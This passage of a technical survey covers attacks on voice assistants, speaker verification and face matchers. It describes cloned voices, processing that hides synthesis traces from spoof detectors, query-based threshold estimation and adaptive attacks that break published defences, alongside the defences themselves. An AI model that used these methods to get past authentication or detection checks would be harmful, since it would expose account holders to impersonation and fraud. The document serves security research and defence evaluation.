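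This attack, too, was tested only on files. The change was at most one ten-thousandth of full scale, or 80 decibels below it. If a loudspeaker played full-scale sound at 85 decibels, the change would reach about 5 decibels, far below the 55 decibels of background noise in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory. MP3 compression also weakened the attack, and only 7% to 13% of attempts transferred to another model. An attacker who sends files straight to a service doesn't have to play the sound through the air, but he still needs to know the model, and the attack must still work after any compression.

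### What the assistant may do without asking again

The harm an accepted command can do depends on what the assistant controls. A request for the weather reveals little, but a command to open a door can let in a burglar. *Light Commands* found that weak protection in voice assistants also exposed connected locks and cars.

A second confirmation, such as unlocking the device, helps even if the recogniser remains easy to fool. In simulated street noise, the Apple Watch recognised its wake word 90% of the time and the airplane-mode command 30% of the time. If these chances were independent, both steps would succeed in 27% of attempts, and an attacker who tried five times would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. Requiring the owner to unlock the device would stop all five attempts, unless the attacker could also unlock it.

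Confirming a command with a spoken "yes" gives much less protection than a fingerprint or a code entered on the screen, which injected sound does not control. An attacker who can inject one command can usually inject another word. Recognising the owner's voice also gives incomplete protection. In the DolphinAttack study, 35 of 89 synthetic voices woke a phone whose Siri had been trained on a different synthetic voice.

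Requiring confirmation makes voice assistants less convenient, since people use them partly to keep their hands free. An assistant could ask for it only before actions that move money, unlock something or send private information. Confirmation would not stop an attack that silences a speaker or prolongs an answer, because neither involves an action that the user would be asked to confirm.

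## Cloned and altered voices against speaker verification

Some banks use speaker verification to confirm callers' identities by voice, and some voice assistants use it to make sure they read private messages aloud only to their owner. An attacker can often find recordings of the victim in online videos and use them to copy their voice.

### How a system enrols a voice and reaches a decision

To enrol, a user records some speech, about 20 to 30 seconds in two of the systems described below. The system stores the embedding of this speech as the reference. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) describes a system that averages the embeddings of several recordings:

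r = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

The average, with which the system compares later recordings, depends less on the noise in any single one.

Some systems ask for the same phrase every time, and others accept any speech. The strictest give the caller a random phrase and use speech recognition to check that he repeated it.

A good copy of the victim's voice should pass the comparison, just as a photograph of the victim gets past a face matcher. Many security products therefore add a detector, a second model that tries to distinguish human from synthetic speech. Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), write the decision of a strict system as three conditions:

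accept if (the voice matches) AND (the speech is human) AND (the words are correct)

Each check also rejects some genuine callers. If the three checks accept 98%, 96% and 97% of them and their errors are independent, only about 91% of genuine callers pass all three.

A system can also combine the matcher and the detector into a single score. *a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple version in which the final score is the matcher's score if the detector accepts the recording and minus infinity otherwise. Other designs combine the two scores more gradually or train one network to do both jobs.

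### Replayed recordings

The simplest attack is to play back a recording of the victim. The voice is the victim's own, so the matcher is likely to accept it. The speech is also human, so a detector has to look for traces of the loudspeaker and the second microphone. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022), a survey, reports that replayed speech in an early round of ASVspoof, a public competition for such detectors, was harder to detect than the synthetic speech in the previous round.

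A random phrase is a better defence, because the attacker is unlikely to have a recording of the victim saying it. Without one, the attacker needs software that can produce new sentences in the victim's voice.

### Cloned voices

Speech synthesis turns text into speech in the victim's voice, while voice conversion makes the attacker's own speech sound like the victim's but keeps the words. In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) tested a public program of each kind, SV2TTS for synthesis and AutoVC for conversion. In their main tests, they gave the programs ten short recordings of each victim, totaling 30 to 120 seconds.

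The victims came from two collections of English speech, VCTK and LibriSpeech, and from a group of 14 volunteers who tested the messaging app WeChat and Amazon's Alexa on their own accounts. These are the results for SV2TTS:

| System | Victims | Cloned phrases per victim | Phrases accepted | Victims with at least one accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblyzer, an open model | 20 from VCTK | 10 | 50.5% | not reported |
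| Resemblyzer | 20 from LibriSpeech | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Microsoft Azure | 40 from both | 10 | 25.5% | 62.5% |
| WeChat | 14 volunteers | 6 | 22% | 64% |
| Alexa | 14 volunteers | 7 | 62% | 100% |

Wenger and colleagues give an average success rate of 63% for WeChat and Alexa, but this combines the share of people for whom the attack worked on WeChat with the share of commands that worked on Alexa. A single cloned phrase worked on WeChat only about one time in five, but WeChat allowed six voice logins a day, so an attacker could have tried all six phrases.

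The Alexa result may be due as much to Alexa's verification as to the clones, because in limited tests another person's ordinary voice sometimes also got access to data that the owner's voice was meant to protect. The perfect score on LibriSpeech also calls for caution. As Wenger and colleagues point out, Resemblyzer and the part of SV2TTS that captures a speaker's voice had the same training objective.

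Some victims were much easier to copy than others. With VCTK speakers, Azure accepted 47% of phrases cloned from women's voices and 8% of those cloned from men's, though it recognised everyone's real voice. Noise in the victim's recordings reduced success to zero on both Azure and Resemblyzer. AutoVC did far worse than SV2TTS, with at most 14.5% of phrases accepted.

The researchers also tested Festvox, a synthesiser from before the deep-learning era. It got past older matchers 90% to 98% of the time, but past the newer Azure and Resemblyzer at most 11% of the time. The rates from 2021 likewise don't show how today's synthesisers would do against today's products.

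### Small changes that move the voice embedding

An attacker can also record his own voice and add a small optimised change, as in the attacks on face images. The recording still sounds like him to a person, but its score for the victim rises above the threshold. Because it contains human speech, a detector trained to find synthetic speech may not flag it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, did this without access to the system's internals. Their attack, FAKEBOB, estimates the gradient from the scores the system returns. The system does not reveal its acceptance threshold, so FAKEBOB first estimates it by raising a recording's score step by step until the system accepts the recording. The score at that point is close to the threshold.

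On two older statistical matchers from the open toolkit Kaldi, 99% of verification attempts succeeded, and a neural matcher gave similar results. The added sound had about 2.7% of the speech's amplitude. The thresholds were lenient, since the two statistical matchers accepted 10% to 11% of ordinary impostors, but the researchers report that a more balanced threshold made little difference.

In a test, Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese service, wrongly accepted only 0.15% of ordinary impostors, but all attacks on its five enrolled speakers succeeded, after about 2,500 queries on average. A limit on failed attempts would stop an attack that needs this many queries, as it would with face matchers.

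Azure returned no scores, so the attack had to rely on transfer from an open system. Azure's verification service rejected 190 of 200 altered recordings as too noisy to judge and accepted one of the other ten. Chen and colleagues report this as a 10% success rate, but it is 0.5% if the rejected recordings are counted. On Azure's identification service, which picks the speaker from an enrolled group, 26% of altered recordings were identified as the chosen target.

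The attack also worked when a loudspeaker played the audio and an iPhone recorded it from one metre away, although the added sound then had a third to a half of the speech's amplitude. Azure's identification service accepted 70% of these recordings as the target. The researchers played only files that had already fooled Azure, so the rate for all files would be closer to 18% (70% of the 26% that had fooled it).

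### Getting a cloned voice past the detector

By 2023, detectors caught most voice clones made with synthesisers from a few years earlier. Kassis and Hengartner selected 474 good fakes of 48 people, made with 13 methods. Six speaker verification systems, including Amazon's commercial Voice ID service, accepted between 60% and nearly 100% of them. Fourteen detectors let through 2% to 4%.

The researchers suspected that the detectors relied on superficial traces of synthesis, such as unnaturally clean silences and an unusual balance of frequencies. They removed or masked these traces with ordinary sound processing, without querying the target, and used their own voice matcher to shift the voice closer to the victim's. The processing took about four seconds per recording. The share of fakes that got past the detectors rose to between 12% and 66%.

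The table shows the estimated success against complete systems, which also check the words. It covers a few of the 70 combinations of detector and matcher:

| Detector | Matcher | Plain clone, 3 attempts | Altered clone, 3 attempts | Altered clone, 6 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | Statistical matcher built with Kaldi | 0% | 90.1% | 99.0% |
| AASIST | Resemblyzer | 5.0% | 40.7% | 64.8% |
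| WAV2VEC | Resemblyzer | 5.0% | 15.4% | 28.5% |
| WAV2VEC | Voice ID | 4.4% | 8.6% | 16.5% |
| LCNN | Voice ID | 1.9% | 4.9% | 9.6% |

The widely quoted 99% therefore applies to the weakest combinations. Kassis and Hengartner say the strongest system let in 8.1% of attackers within three attempts, but their results include a lower figure, 4.9%, for the last combination in the table.

They calculated the success rate over n attempts from the success rate p of one attempt, as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, rather than measuring it. This formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and the results of Wenger and colleagues suggest that it overestimates the attacker's success. If Azure had accepted each cloned phrase with an independent chance of 25.5%, about 95% of the victims would have had at least one success in ten tries. Only 62.5% did, because some voices are easy to copy while clones of others are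 rejected every time. An attacker who switches between synthesisers might do better than one who, as in that study, uses only one.

Kassis and Hengartner also sent the recordings over real telephone calls. They kept only the eight detectors that still worked on calls and adjusted the thresholds of some. WAV2VEC, which its developers designed for telephone speech, accepted 1.5% of plain clones and 6.0% of altered ones. The other seven accepted 8% to 14% of plain clones, up from 2% to 3% in the direct test. They accepted 22% to 57% of altered clones. Five of the eight detectors accepted more altered clones by telephone than in the direct test, although the paper describes the attack as less successful by telephone.

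Voice ID had no detector during these experiments. Amazon added one after the researchers reported their findings, but the researchers did not test it.

### One cost for three kinds of error

A system with a matcher and a detector can reject a genuine user, accept an ordinary impostor, or accept a fake. Researchers used to put the last two groups together and report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Shim and colleagues object that this figure then depends on how many fakes the test happens to contain. They proposed a cost called the a-DCF (architecture-agnostic detection cost function), which adds up the three errors with explicit weights:

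a-DCF = C₁ × P(user) × share of users rejected + C₂ × P(impostor) × share of impostors accepted + C₃ × P(fake) × share of fakes accepted

The probabilities are how often the operator expects to meet each group, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the costs of one error of each kind. The result is divided by the cost of accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, whichever is lower. A value of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than having no system.

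Suppose that system A rejects 5% of users and accepts 1% of impostors and 10% of fakes. System B is stricter and rejects 8% of users, but accepts only 3% of fakes and the same 1% of impostors. (These error rates are invented.) Shim and colleagues suggest a cost of 1 for a rejected user and 10 for either kind of false acceptance. If 94% of attempts come from users, 1% from impostors and 5% from fakes, the cost for system A is

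1 × 0.94 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.098

Rejecting everyone would cost 0.94 and accepting everyone 0.60, so the normalised cost is 0.098 / 0.60, or 0.16. The same calculation for both systems, with fakes at 5% and at 1% of attempts, gives:

| Share of attempts that are fakes | System A | System B | Cheaper system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.163 | 0.152 | B |
| 1% | 0.300 | 0.412 | A |

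Which system is better therefore depends on how often attackers call, which an operator may not know. Competitions usually report the minimum a-DCF, the lowest cost that any threshold would have given on the test data. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, so the actual cost will normally be higher. Kurnaz and Mishra (2024), in *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification*, train a system to minimise the a-DCF directly.

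### What ASVspoof 5 shows about current detectors

The a-DCF was the main measure for complete systems in ASVspoof 5, the latest edition of the competition. Wang (2026) reports that its data come from about 2,000 speakers, up from about 100 in earlier editions, recorded in varied conditions instead of studios. Volunteers from the research community contributed attacks made with 32 algorithms.

According to *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), developers train detectors on 400 speakers and 8 attack algorithms, and the final test uses 737 other speakers and 16 other algorithms. The test has 680,774 recordings, about four fifths of them fake. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) describes the test attacks as synthesis, conversion and adversarial attacks. The results therefore do not measure performance on replayed recordings.

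*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) summarises the entries of 53 teams. Many did well, but performance fell under adversarial attacks and on recordings that had been compressed with a neural codec, which uses a neural network to rebuild the sound. These codecs presumably leave traces in genuine speech that resemble those of synthesis.

Performance can depend heavily on the training data. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) gives a minimum a-DCF of 0.281 for a complete system under rules that restricted the training material, and 0.076 when the team could use large pre-trained models. Even the better system's a-DCF varied widely by attack, from 0.037 for one to 0.197 for A28.

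*ASASVIcomtech* (2024), another entry, had an equal error rate of 1.17% on uncompressed recordings. It did much worse on speech compressed with one neural codec combined with MP3, and with a codec limited to 8,000 samples a second, the usual rate for telephone calls. At that rate, a recording contains nothing above 4,000 hertz, so any traces of synthesis at higher frequencies are lost. The error rate was about 5% for four attacks that included Malacopula, an adversarial filter.

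Results from October 2026 suggest that compression has become a smaller problem than unfamiliar synthesisers. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports these equal error rates for one detector:

| Test | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5, all attacks | 3.60% |
| Ten of the eleven numbered codec conditions at most | 3.49% |
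| Most heavily compressed condition | 4.48% |
| Easiest attack (A29) | 0.48% |
| Hardest attack (A28) | 7.74% |
| SpoofCeleb, another collection of fake speech | 0.03% |

At an equal error rate of 3.60%, the detector would accept about 19,500 of the roughly 542,000 fakes in the test and reject about 5,000 of the 139,000 genuine recordings. Apart from the most heavily compressed condition, the codecs made little difference, with rates between 2.88% and 3.49%. Rates varied much more between attacks. A28 was also the hardest attack for the 2024 system with the pre-trained models. It is not one of the four attacks that *ASASVIcomtech* links to the Malacopula filter, so a synthesiser can be hard to detect without that filter.

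The near-perfect result on SpoofCeleb does not reliably predict how well the same detector would handle a new synthesiser. The codec results also need some caution. *Spooftral* (2026) notes that ASVspoof 5 applies codecs to both genuine and fake speech, so a detector cannot simply treat compression as a sign of fakery, but a real call can also lose or delay parts of the sound.

### When altering the words also alters the voice

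A system that requires the speaker to say a random phrase checks the words and the voice in the same recording. An attacker could try to alter an old recording of the victim so that the speech recogniser transcribes it as the required phrase, but the change might also stop the voice matcher from recognising the victim.

Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, measured this effect, which they call identity drift. They took one recording from each of 109 speakers and altered it to make the recogniser DeepSpeech write each of 16 target phrases, using the method of Carlini and Wagner. They then used two speaker models, ECAPA-TDNN and a ResNet, to compare each altered recording with the original. The table shows how many still matched at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%:

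| Target phrase | Altered recordings | Still matched, ECAPA-TDNN | Still matched, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| "open the door" | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| "call emergency services" | 109 | 97.2% | 98.2% |
| "shhh she sees the sea fish" | 109 | 99.1% | 100% |
| "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" | 109 | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| A 17-word sentence about engines | 47 | 68.1% | 74.5% |
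| A 19-word sentence about a wizard | 81 | 44.4% | 71.6% |

Dar and colleagues emphasise the damage to the speaker's identity, but the short phrases are more worrying for a system that checks both words and voice. The recogniser could transcribe an altered recording of the victim as "open the door" while the recording still matches the victim's voice. The voice matcher provides some protection only when the requested phrase is long.

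The protection may be greater than the table suggests, because the researchers compared each altered recording with its own unaltered version. A working system would compare it with speech from another day, which scores lower even without alteration. The drift is away from the original speaker, so it could cause a system to reject a genuine user, but the experiment does not show that it would help an attacker match a chosen person.

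Dar and colleagues attribute much of the drift to particular speech sounds, especially hissing consonants such as "s" and "sh". Their results support this only weakly, since the phrase made mostly of these sounds still matched almost every time. Longer phrases also required louder changes, and the paper doesn't compare these changes with ordinary noise of the same strength, so noise alone might explain part of the effect.

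DeepSpeech dates from 2014, and the researchers had full knowledge of it. They worked only with audio files, without a loudspeaker or a telephone line. A newer recogniser might require a different or louder change to produce the same words, so these rates cannot be applied to current products. In any case, a long random phrase would do little against a cloned voice, because a synthesiser can produce any sentence the system requires.

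## Defences built into the model, and how research tests them

Liveness and injection checks test whether a picture is genuine before the system compares it with anything. Developers can also make the face matcher or speech recogniser itself harder to fool by training it on altered inputs, cleaning each input first, adding a detector for alterations, or averaging the model's answers over many noisy copies of the input. Many of the gains reported for these defences, though often impressive, vanished under attacks designed for the specific defence.

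### What a robustness claim has to specify

A claim that a system "resists 95% of attacks" means little without a description of the attacks, which researchers call a threat model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, an early benchmark of 15 ordinary face networks, nine defended ones and two commercial services, describe the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For anyone else to check a claim, it should also state the number of queries, the threshold and what counts as success:

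| What to state | Example for face verification | Example for speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Match one chosen person | Produce one chosen sentence |
| Knowledge | A full copy of the model and its defence | The public model that the developer adapted |
| Limit on changes | At most 4 levels per colour value | Signal-to-noise ratio of at least 35 decibels |
| Queries | Ten per account | None |
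| Threshold | The score that gives an FMR of one in a million | None, because the recogniser always returns a text |
| Success | A match within three attempts | A transcript identical to the target |

The threshold alone can change a result completely. Suppose that ten altered photographs score 0.71, 0.64, 0.57, 0.52, 0.45, 0.42, 0.38, 0.35, 0.32 and 0.24 against their victims. (These scores and the thresholds below are invented.)

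| False match rate (FMR) | Threshold | Photographs that match | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 0.30 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 4 of 10 | 40% |

A paper could report either figure for the same pictures and the same model. The lower figure may also overstate the system's security, because some attack programs stop as soon as a picture passes the threshold. If this program was aiming for 0.30, an attacker who knew that the real threshold was 0.48 would have let it run longer. Testers should therefore repeat the attack at each threshold instead of rescoring old pictures.

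Yang and colleagues set each network's threshold to give the best accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). For ArcFace, this was a cosine of about 0.28, far more lenient than a bank would want. They conclude that impersonation is harder than evasion, but when they had full knowledge of the network and limited the change to each colour value, their multi-step gradient attack needed a smaller change for impersonation than for evasion on 14 of the 15 networks. The low thresholds probably explain this, because a stranger's score has to rise only a little to be accepted, while a genuine user's score has to fall a long way to be rejected. A stricter threshold would make impersonation harder and evasion easier.

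### Training on altered inputs

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. They look for settings w that solve

minimise over w: average of [ maximum over |dᵢ| ≤ e of L(x + d, y) ]

Here L is the training loss, x a training example, y its correct answer and d a change within the limit e. For each batch of examples, the software runs an attack to find the change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the model to give the correct answer despite that change.

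This makes the model's output respond less steeply to small changes. In the earlier example, changing every colour value by four levels raised the similarity by 0.45. Training that cut every slope to a tenth would reduce the gain to 0.045.

Yang and colleagues measured how large a change had to be for half of the impersonation attempts to succeed. Their multi-step attack limits the change to each colour value. The Carlini and Wagner attack limits the overall size of the change, which the table gives as a root-mean-square average per value:

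| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Multi-step attack | Carlini and Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (15 networks) | 98.2% to 99.7% | 0.8 to 1.4 levels | 0.4 to 0.7 levels |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.2 levels | 0.7 levels |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.8 levels | 2.0 levels |
| Adversarial training | 91.3% | 10.2 levels | 2.1 levels |

Adversarial training gave the most protection, but the trained network misjudged about one in 11 ordinary pairs, which would make it useless at a border. It also protected less well against the attack that limits the overall size of the change, a kind of limit not used in training. Training took a lot of computation because the software computed nine attack steps for every batch before making a single adjustment.

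Accuracy on unaltered images did not predict robustness. ResNet50, one of the most accurate undefended networks at 99.7%, failed at a change of 1.05 levels, while FaceNet, at 99.2%, did not fail until 1.31. Small networks designed for phones were generally the easiest to fool.

For speech, *TransferBreaker* (October 2026) tested adversarial training on four open recognisers that the researchers had adapted to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacks were untargeted and added sound at about 4.5% of the speech's amplitude. Adversarial training reduced the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%, but raised it on ordinary recordings from 16.4% to 20.3%. It also increased the time the medium version of Whisper needed for one pass through about 30 hours of training speech from 25 minutes to 2.9 hours.

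The benefit of training a model on attacks depends on which attacks are used. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that models trained this way remain vulnerable to other methods, and the attack by Liao and colleagues, which alters speech features instead of sound samples, succeeded against such models.

### Cleaning the input

A filter can blur away an attacker's small changes before the model processes a picture. In *Iterative Window Mean Filter*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) repeatedly pick a random 3-by-3-pixel square and replace the nine values in each colour channel with their average. If an attacker raised five of the nine values by 4 levels and lowered the other four by 4, the average changes by only 0.44. The filter also blurs the face, so they recover the lost detail with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to restore damaged pictures.

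Most diffusion cleaners use random noise instead of a filter. They add enough to mask the attacker's changes, and the network then removes the noise step by step. If they add too little, the attack still works, but too much also erases the details that distinguish one person from another, and the network fills in plausible details that may not match any real person.

*FaceGuard* (2020) describes a cleaner that worked well against an existing attack. The paper reports that ArcFace matched only 34.27% of altered photographs to the right person at an FMR of 0.1%, but 77.46% after cleaning. Kilany and Mahfouz explain that some systems clean only the pictures a detector has flagged, so that cleaning does not cause genuine users to be rejected.

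Cleaners work much less well when the attacker prepares for them. When Wang, Sun and colleagues tested this, attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time against DiffPure, a well-known diffusion cleaner, and 77.4% of the time against their own method. They say their method meets all four of their requirements for an ideal defence: accuracy, security, protection against many kinds of attack, and resistance to attackers who know the defence. The 77.4% success rate makes it hard to agree that it meets the last requirement.

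JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, hardly affected accuracy in RobFR. It roughly doubled the change that the multi-step attack needed, but the change that the Carlini and Wagner attack needed stayed within the range for undefended networks. Testing with only the multi-step attack would have made compression look like a useful defence.

In speech recognition, cleaning can do more harm than good. *TransferBreaker* gives these word error rates for the medium version of Whisper, adapted to Portuguese:

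| Defence | Ordinary recordings | Recordings under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| CleanUNet, an ordinary noise remover | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion cleaner | 29.4% | 54.4% |
| Adversarial training | 16.1% | 42.9% |

The diffusion cleaner more than doubled the errors on ordinary recordings, which make up nearly all of a typical service's traffic. It still protected less well than adversarial training, even against an attack not designed to get past it.

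### Detecting altered inputs

A detector leaves the face matcher or speech recogniser unchanged and rejects inputs that look altered. Its main drawbacks are false alarms and extra computation. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held with the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). Entrants in the detection track had to tell altered pictures from clean ones, while those in the resilience track had to build a face matcher that kept working on altered pictures.

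The organisers gave entrants pictures made with ten attack methods and kept a private test set made with four. They computed the optimised attacks on a public ArcFace model, so success depended on transfer. The best detectors scored as follows:

| Entry | Altered pictures missed | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry (winner) | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% |
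| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |

BioLab's small network learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately, then added up the scores to decide whether a picture was altered. It missed very few altered pictures, but its false alarm rate was about 25 times the best false non-match rate (FNMR) in NIST's visa test. If a bank used it, the detector would wrongly turn away far more customers than a good matcher would.

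Team-Roma won the resilience track by blurring each picture slightly before passing it to FaceNet. The organisers combined the equal error rate (EER) under attack with the attack success rate:

robustness score = (1 − EER) × (1 − attack success rate)

Team-Roma's score was (1 − 0.259) × (1 − 0.308), or 0.51. Its results varied enormously by attack:

| Attack | Goal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
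| Changing the most significant bits of pixel values | Evasion | 81.8% |
| Black grid over the face | Evasion | 71.1% |
| Gradient attack in patches | Evasion | 40.6% |
| Gradient attack in patches | Impersonation | 19.8% |
| Gradient attack at several image scales | Evasion | 14.0% |
| Gradient attack at several image scales | Impersonation | 6.1% |

The two most damaging methods use no gradients and are easy to see. Their results are closer to damaged pictures than to typical adversarial examples, and the organisers did not use them for impersonation. The only entry that used adversarial training did badly, with an EER of 39% even on clean pictures, where guessing would give 50%. Tremoço and colleagues suggest that the details of the training matter a great deal.

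The organisers made the competition's attack pictures without consulting the entries, and no attacker got to study the winning detector and try again. The winning scores therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The organisers also describe the private attacks as unseen, although the patch method appears in both lists.

One detector for manipulated speech transcribes the first part of a recording on its own and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. For ordinary speech, the two should agree. An attacker usually computes a change for the whole recording, so cutting it can destroy the hidden sentence. The detector needs a second transcription but does not alter the recogniser's output.

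Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past the defence by also requiring the altered recording, when cut to its first quarter, half or three quarters, to produce the opening of the target sentence. The attack succeeded every time. The added requirement raised the median size of the largest change to any sound sample only from 41 to 46, on a scale with 65,536 steps.

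### Why attacks designed for a defence so often succeed

The attack on the speech detector was adaptive, meaning the attacker designed it with knowledge of the defence. (Kim and colleagues use "non-adaptive" in a different sense, to describe queries.) Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences, twelve of them for images, from three leading machine learning conferences, and greatly weakened all thirteen.

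Researchers already knew such tests were necessary. Almost none ran them in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues found that the tests were too weak, often because researchers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence. Better attacks needed no new techniques and were usually simpler than those in the original papers.

Some defences only hide the gradient and leave the model's weaknesses in place. One replaced a standard part of the network with a function that jumps at many points, so the slope at any one point is a poor guide to what happens nearby. An attacker can still find the weaknesses with queries or by using a smoother substitute for that function. If a cleaning step has no usable gradient, the attacker can run it as normal but compute the gradient as if the step changed nothing.

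Randomness can similarly make a defence look stronger than it is. A defence called ME-Net randomly deletes many pixels and fills them in again, so the gradient changes direction each time. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, which reduced the model's accuracy under attack on small photographs of objects from 35% to 15%. For a version that also used adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone. The random deletions had apparently weakened the training by keeping the strongest attacks out of it.

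Weak tests can often be spotted from their results. An attack that takes the defence into account should nearly always do better than one that ignores it, and an attack that can change the input without limit should always succeed eventually. If a paper's results break either rule, the attack probably has a fault. The inventors of the speech detector reported that an unlimited attack sometimes failed, which made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious.

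Defences are still sometimes tested only against attacks that don't take them into account. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises a study that tested an improved cleaner only against the attack that had beaten the old version. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read pictures of web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, the model was right on 40.0% of 60 attacked pages when the attacker ignored the compression, but on 8.3% when the attacker prepared for it.

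Keeping secret which diffusion model cleans the input may not help much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes a simple attack that was optimised against one such model but also worked against others, and that beat several attacks designed for this kind of defence. The experiments used image classifiers, so the exact rates don't carry over to face matchers, but the method would be the same.

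### Guarantees from averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee that covers every possible attack within a certain size. The system makes many copies of the input, adds independent random noise to every value in each copy, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this method. If a share p of noisy copies gives the same answer, no change smaller than

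radius = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

Suppose that noisy copies of a stranger's photograph form a cloud, and 99% of them fall on the "no match" side of the boundary. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker shifts the cloud. The cloud's centre is then 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. The attacker has to move the centre to the boundary before half the copies match.

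With colour values scaled from 0 to 1 and s = 0.25, the guarantee works out as follows for a 112 by 112 colour image. The last column spreads the whole change evenly over 37,632 values and converts it to the usual 255 levels:

| Share of copies that agree (p) | Φ⁻¹(p) | Radius | Change per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.08 levels |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.42 levels |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 | 0.76 levels |
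| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.77 | 1.02 levels |

At p = 0.99, the guarantee covers changes of less than one level per value, even though the system adds noise with a standard deviation of 64 levels. The guaranteed range is still larger than the 0.4 to 0.7 levels at which half of the Carlini and Wagner impersonations succeeded in RobFR. But it is well below the 2.1 levels that adversarial training withstood in the same test, although adversarial training offers no guarantee.

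The radius is too small to cover visible objects such as patterned glasses. A change confined to a tenth of the picture can be about 2.4 levels per value and stay within the radius, but the earlier rough estimate for a worn pattern was 40 levels. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also describes the Shadow Attack, which makes a change that is larger than the radius but still invisible to people. The altered picture then receives a valid-looking guarantee for the wrong answer.

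The system has to estimate the share p. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, it needs about 688 noisy copies that all give the same answer, so each comparison takes hundreds of times as much computing. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that the system has to abstain if too few copies agree. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022), which extends the method to classification by embeddings, also describes the amount of computing as an unsolved problem.

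For face verification, a guarantee against impersonation is useful only alongside the false non-match rate (FNMR) under the same noise, because a matcher that rejected everybody would have p = 1 for every stranger and therefore a strong guarantee. Noise of 64 levels could make an ordinary face network reject more people, including genuine users, so developers would have to train it on noisy faces.

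*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) offers a guarantee better suited to face matching, a minimum cosine similarity between the clean embedding and the smoothed one. Suppose a stranger's embedding is 90 degrees from the victim's and the system accepts anything within 68 degrees, a cosine threshold of 0.37. The stranger can't match if his embedding is guaranteed to stay within 22 degrees of where it started, a cosine of at least 0.93.

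Speech is harder to protect this way. A five-second recording has 80,000 samples, and at p = 0.99 the largest change the guarantee covers is about 42 decibels quieter than the noise the system adds. Covering an attack 40 decibels quieter than the speech would therefore require noise slightly louder than the speech. Olivier and Raj found noise that loud about as damaging to Whisper as such an attack, so the defence would help little unless the model were specially trained to handle noise. The guarantee also requires more than half of the noisy copies to produce the same transcript, which is unlikely for a long sentence.

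### Defending against one likely attacker

A defence can be designed to protect only against attackers with limited knowledge. *TransferBreaker* shows that keeping an adapted speech recogniser private offers little protection by itself if attackers have the public model it was adapted from. Attacks computed only on the public model raised the adapted models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, and adapting a model with up to 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the weakness. The attacks only had to cause errors, not produce a chosen sentence.

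TransferBreaker changes how the organisation adapts the public model. It trains the new model partly on attacks computed on the public model, as an outsider's would be, and partly on attacks that start from the public model's gradient and shift gradually towards the new model's. A penalty also keeps the new model's internal representation of an altered recording close to the public model's representation of the clean one.

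The researchers tested three kinds of attacker. Each row below averages or covers a different set of models and languages, so only the two defences within a row are comparable:

| What the attacker has | Word error rate with ordinary adversarial training | Word error rate with TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | 42.8% | 27.8% |
| An imitation of the private model, trained with the same defence | 45.0% | 43.1% |
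| The private model itself | 54.1% to 61.6% | 54.5% to 61.0% |

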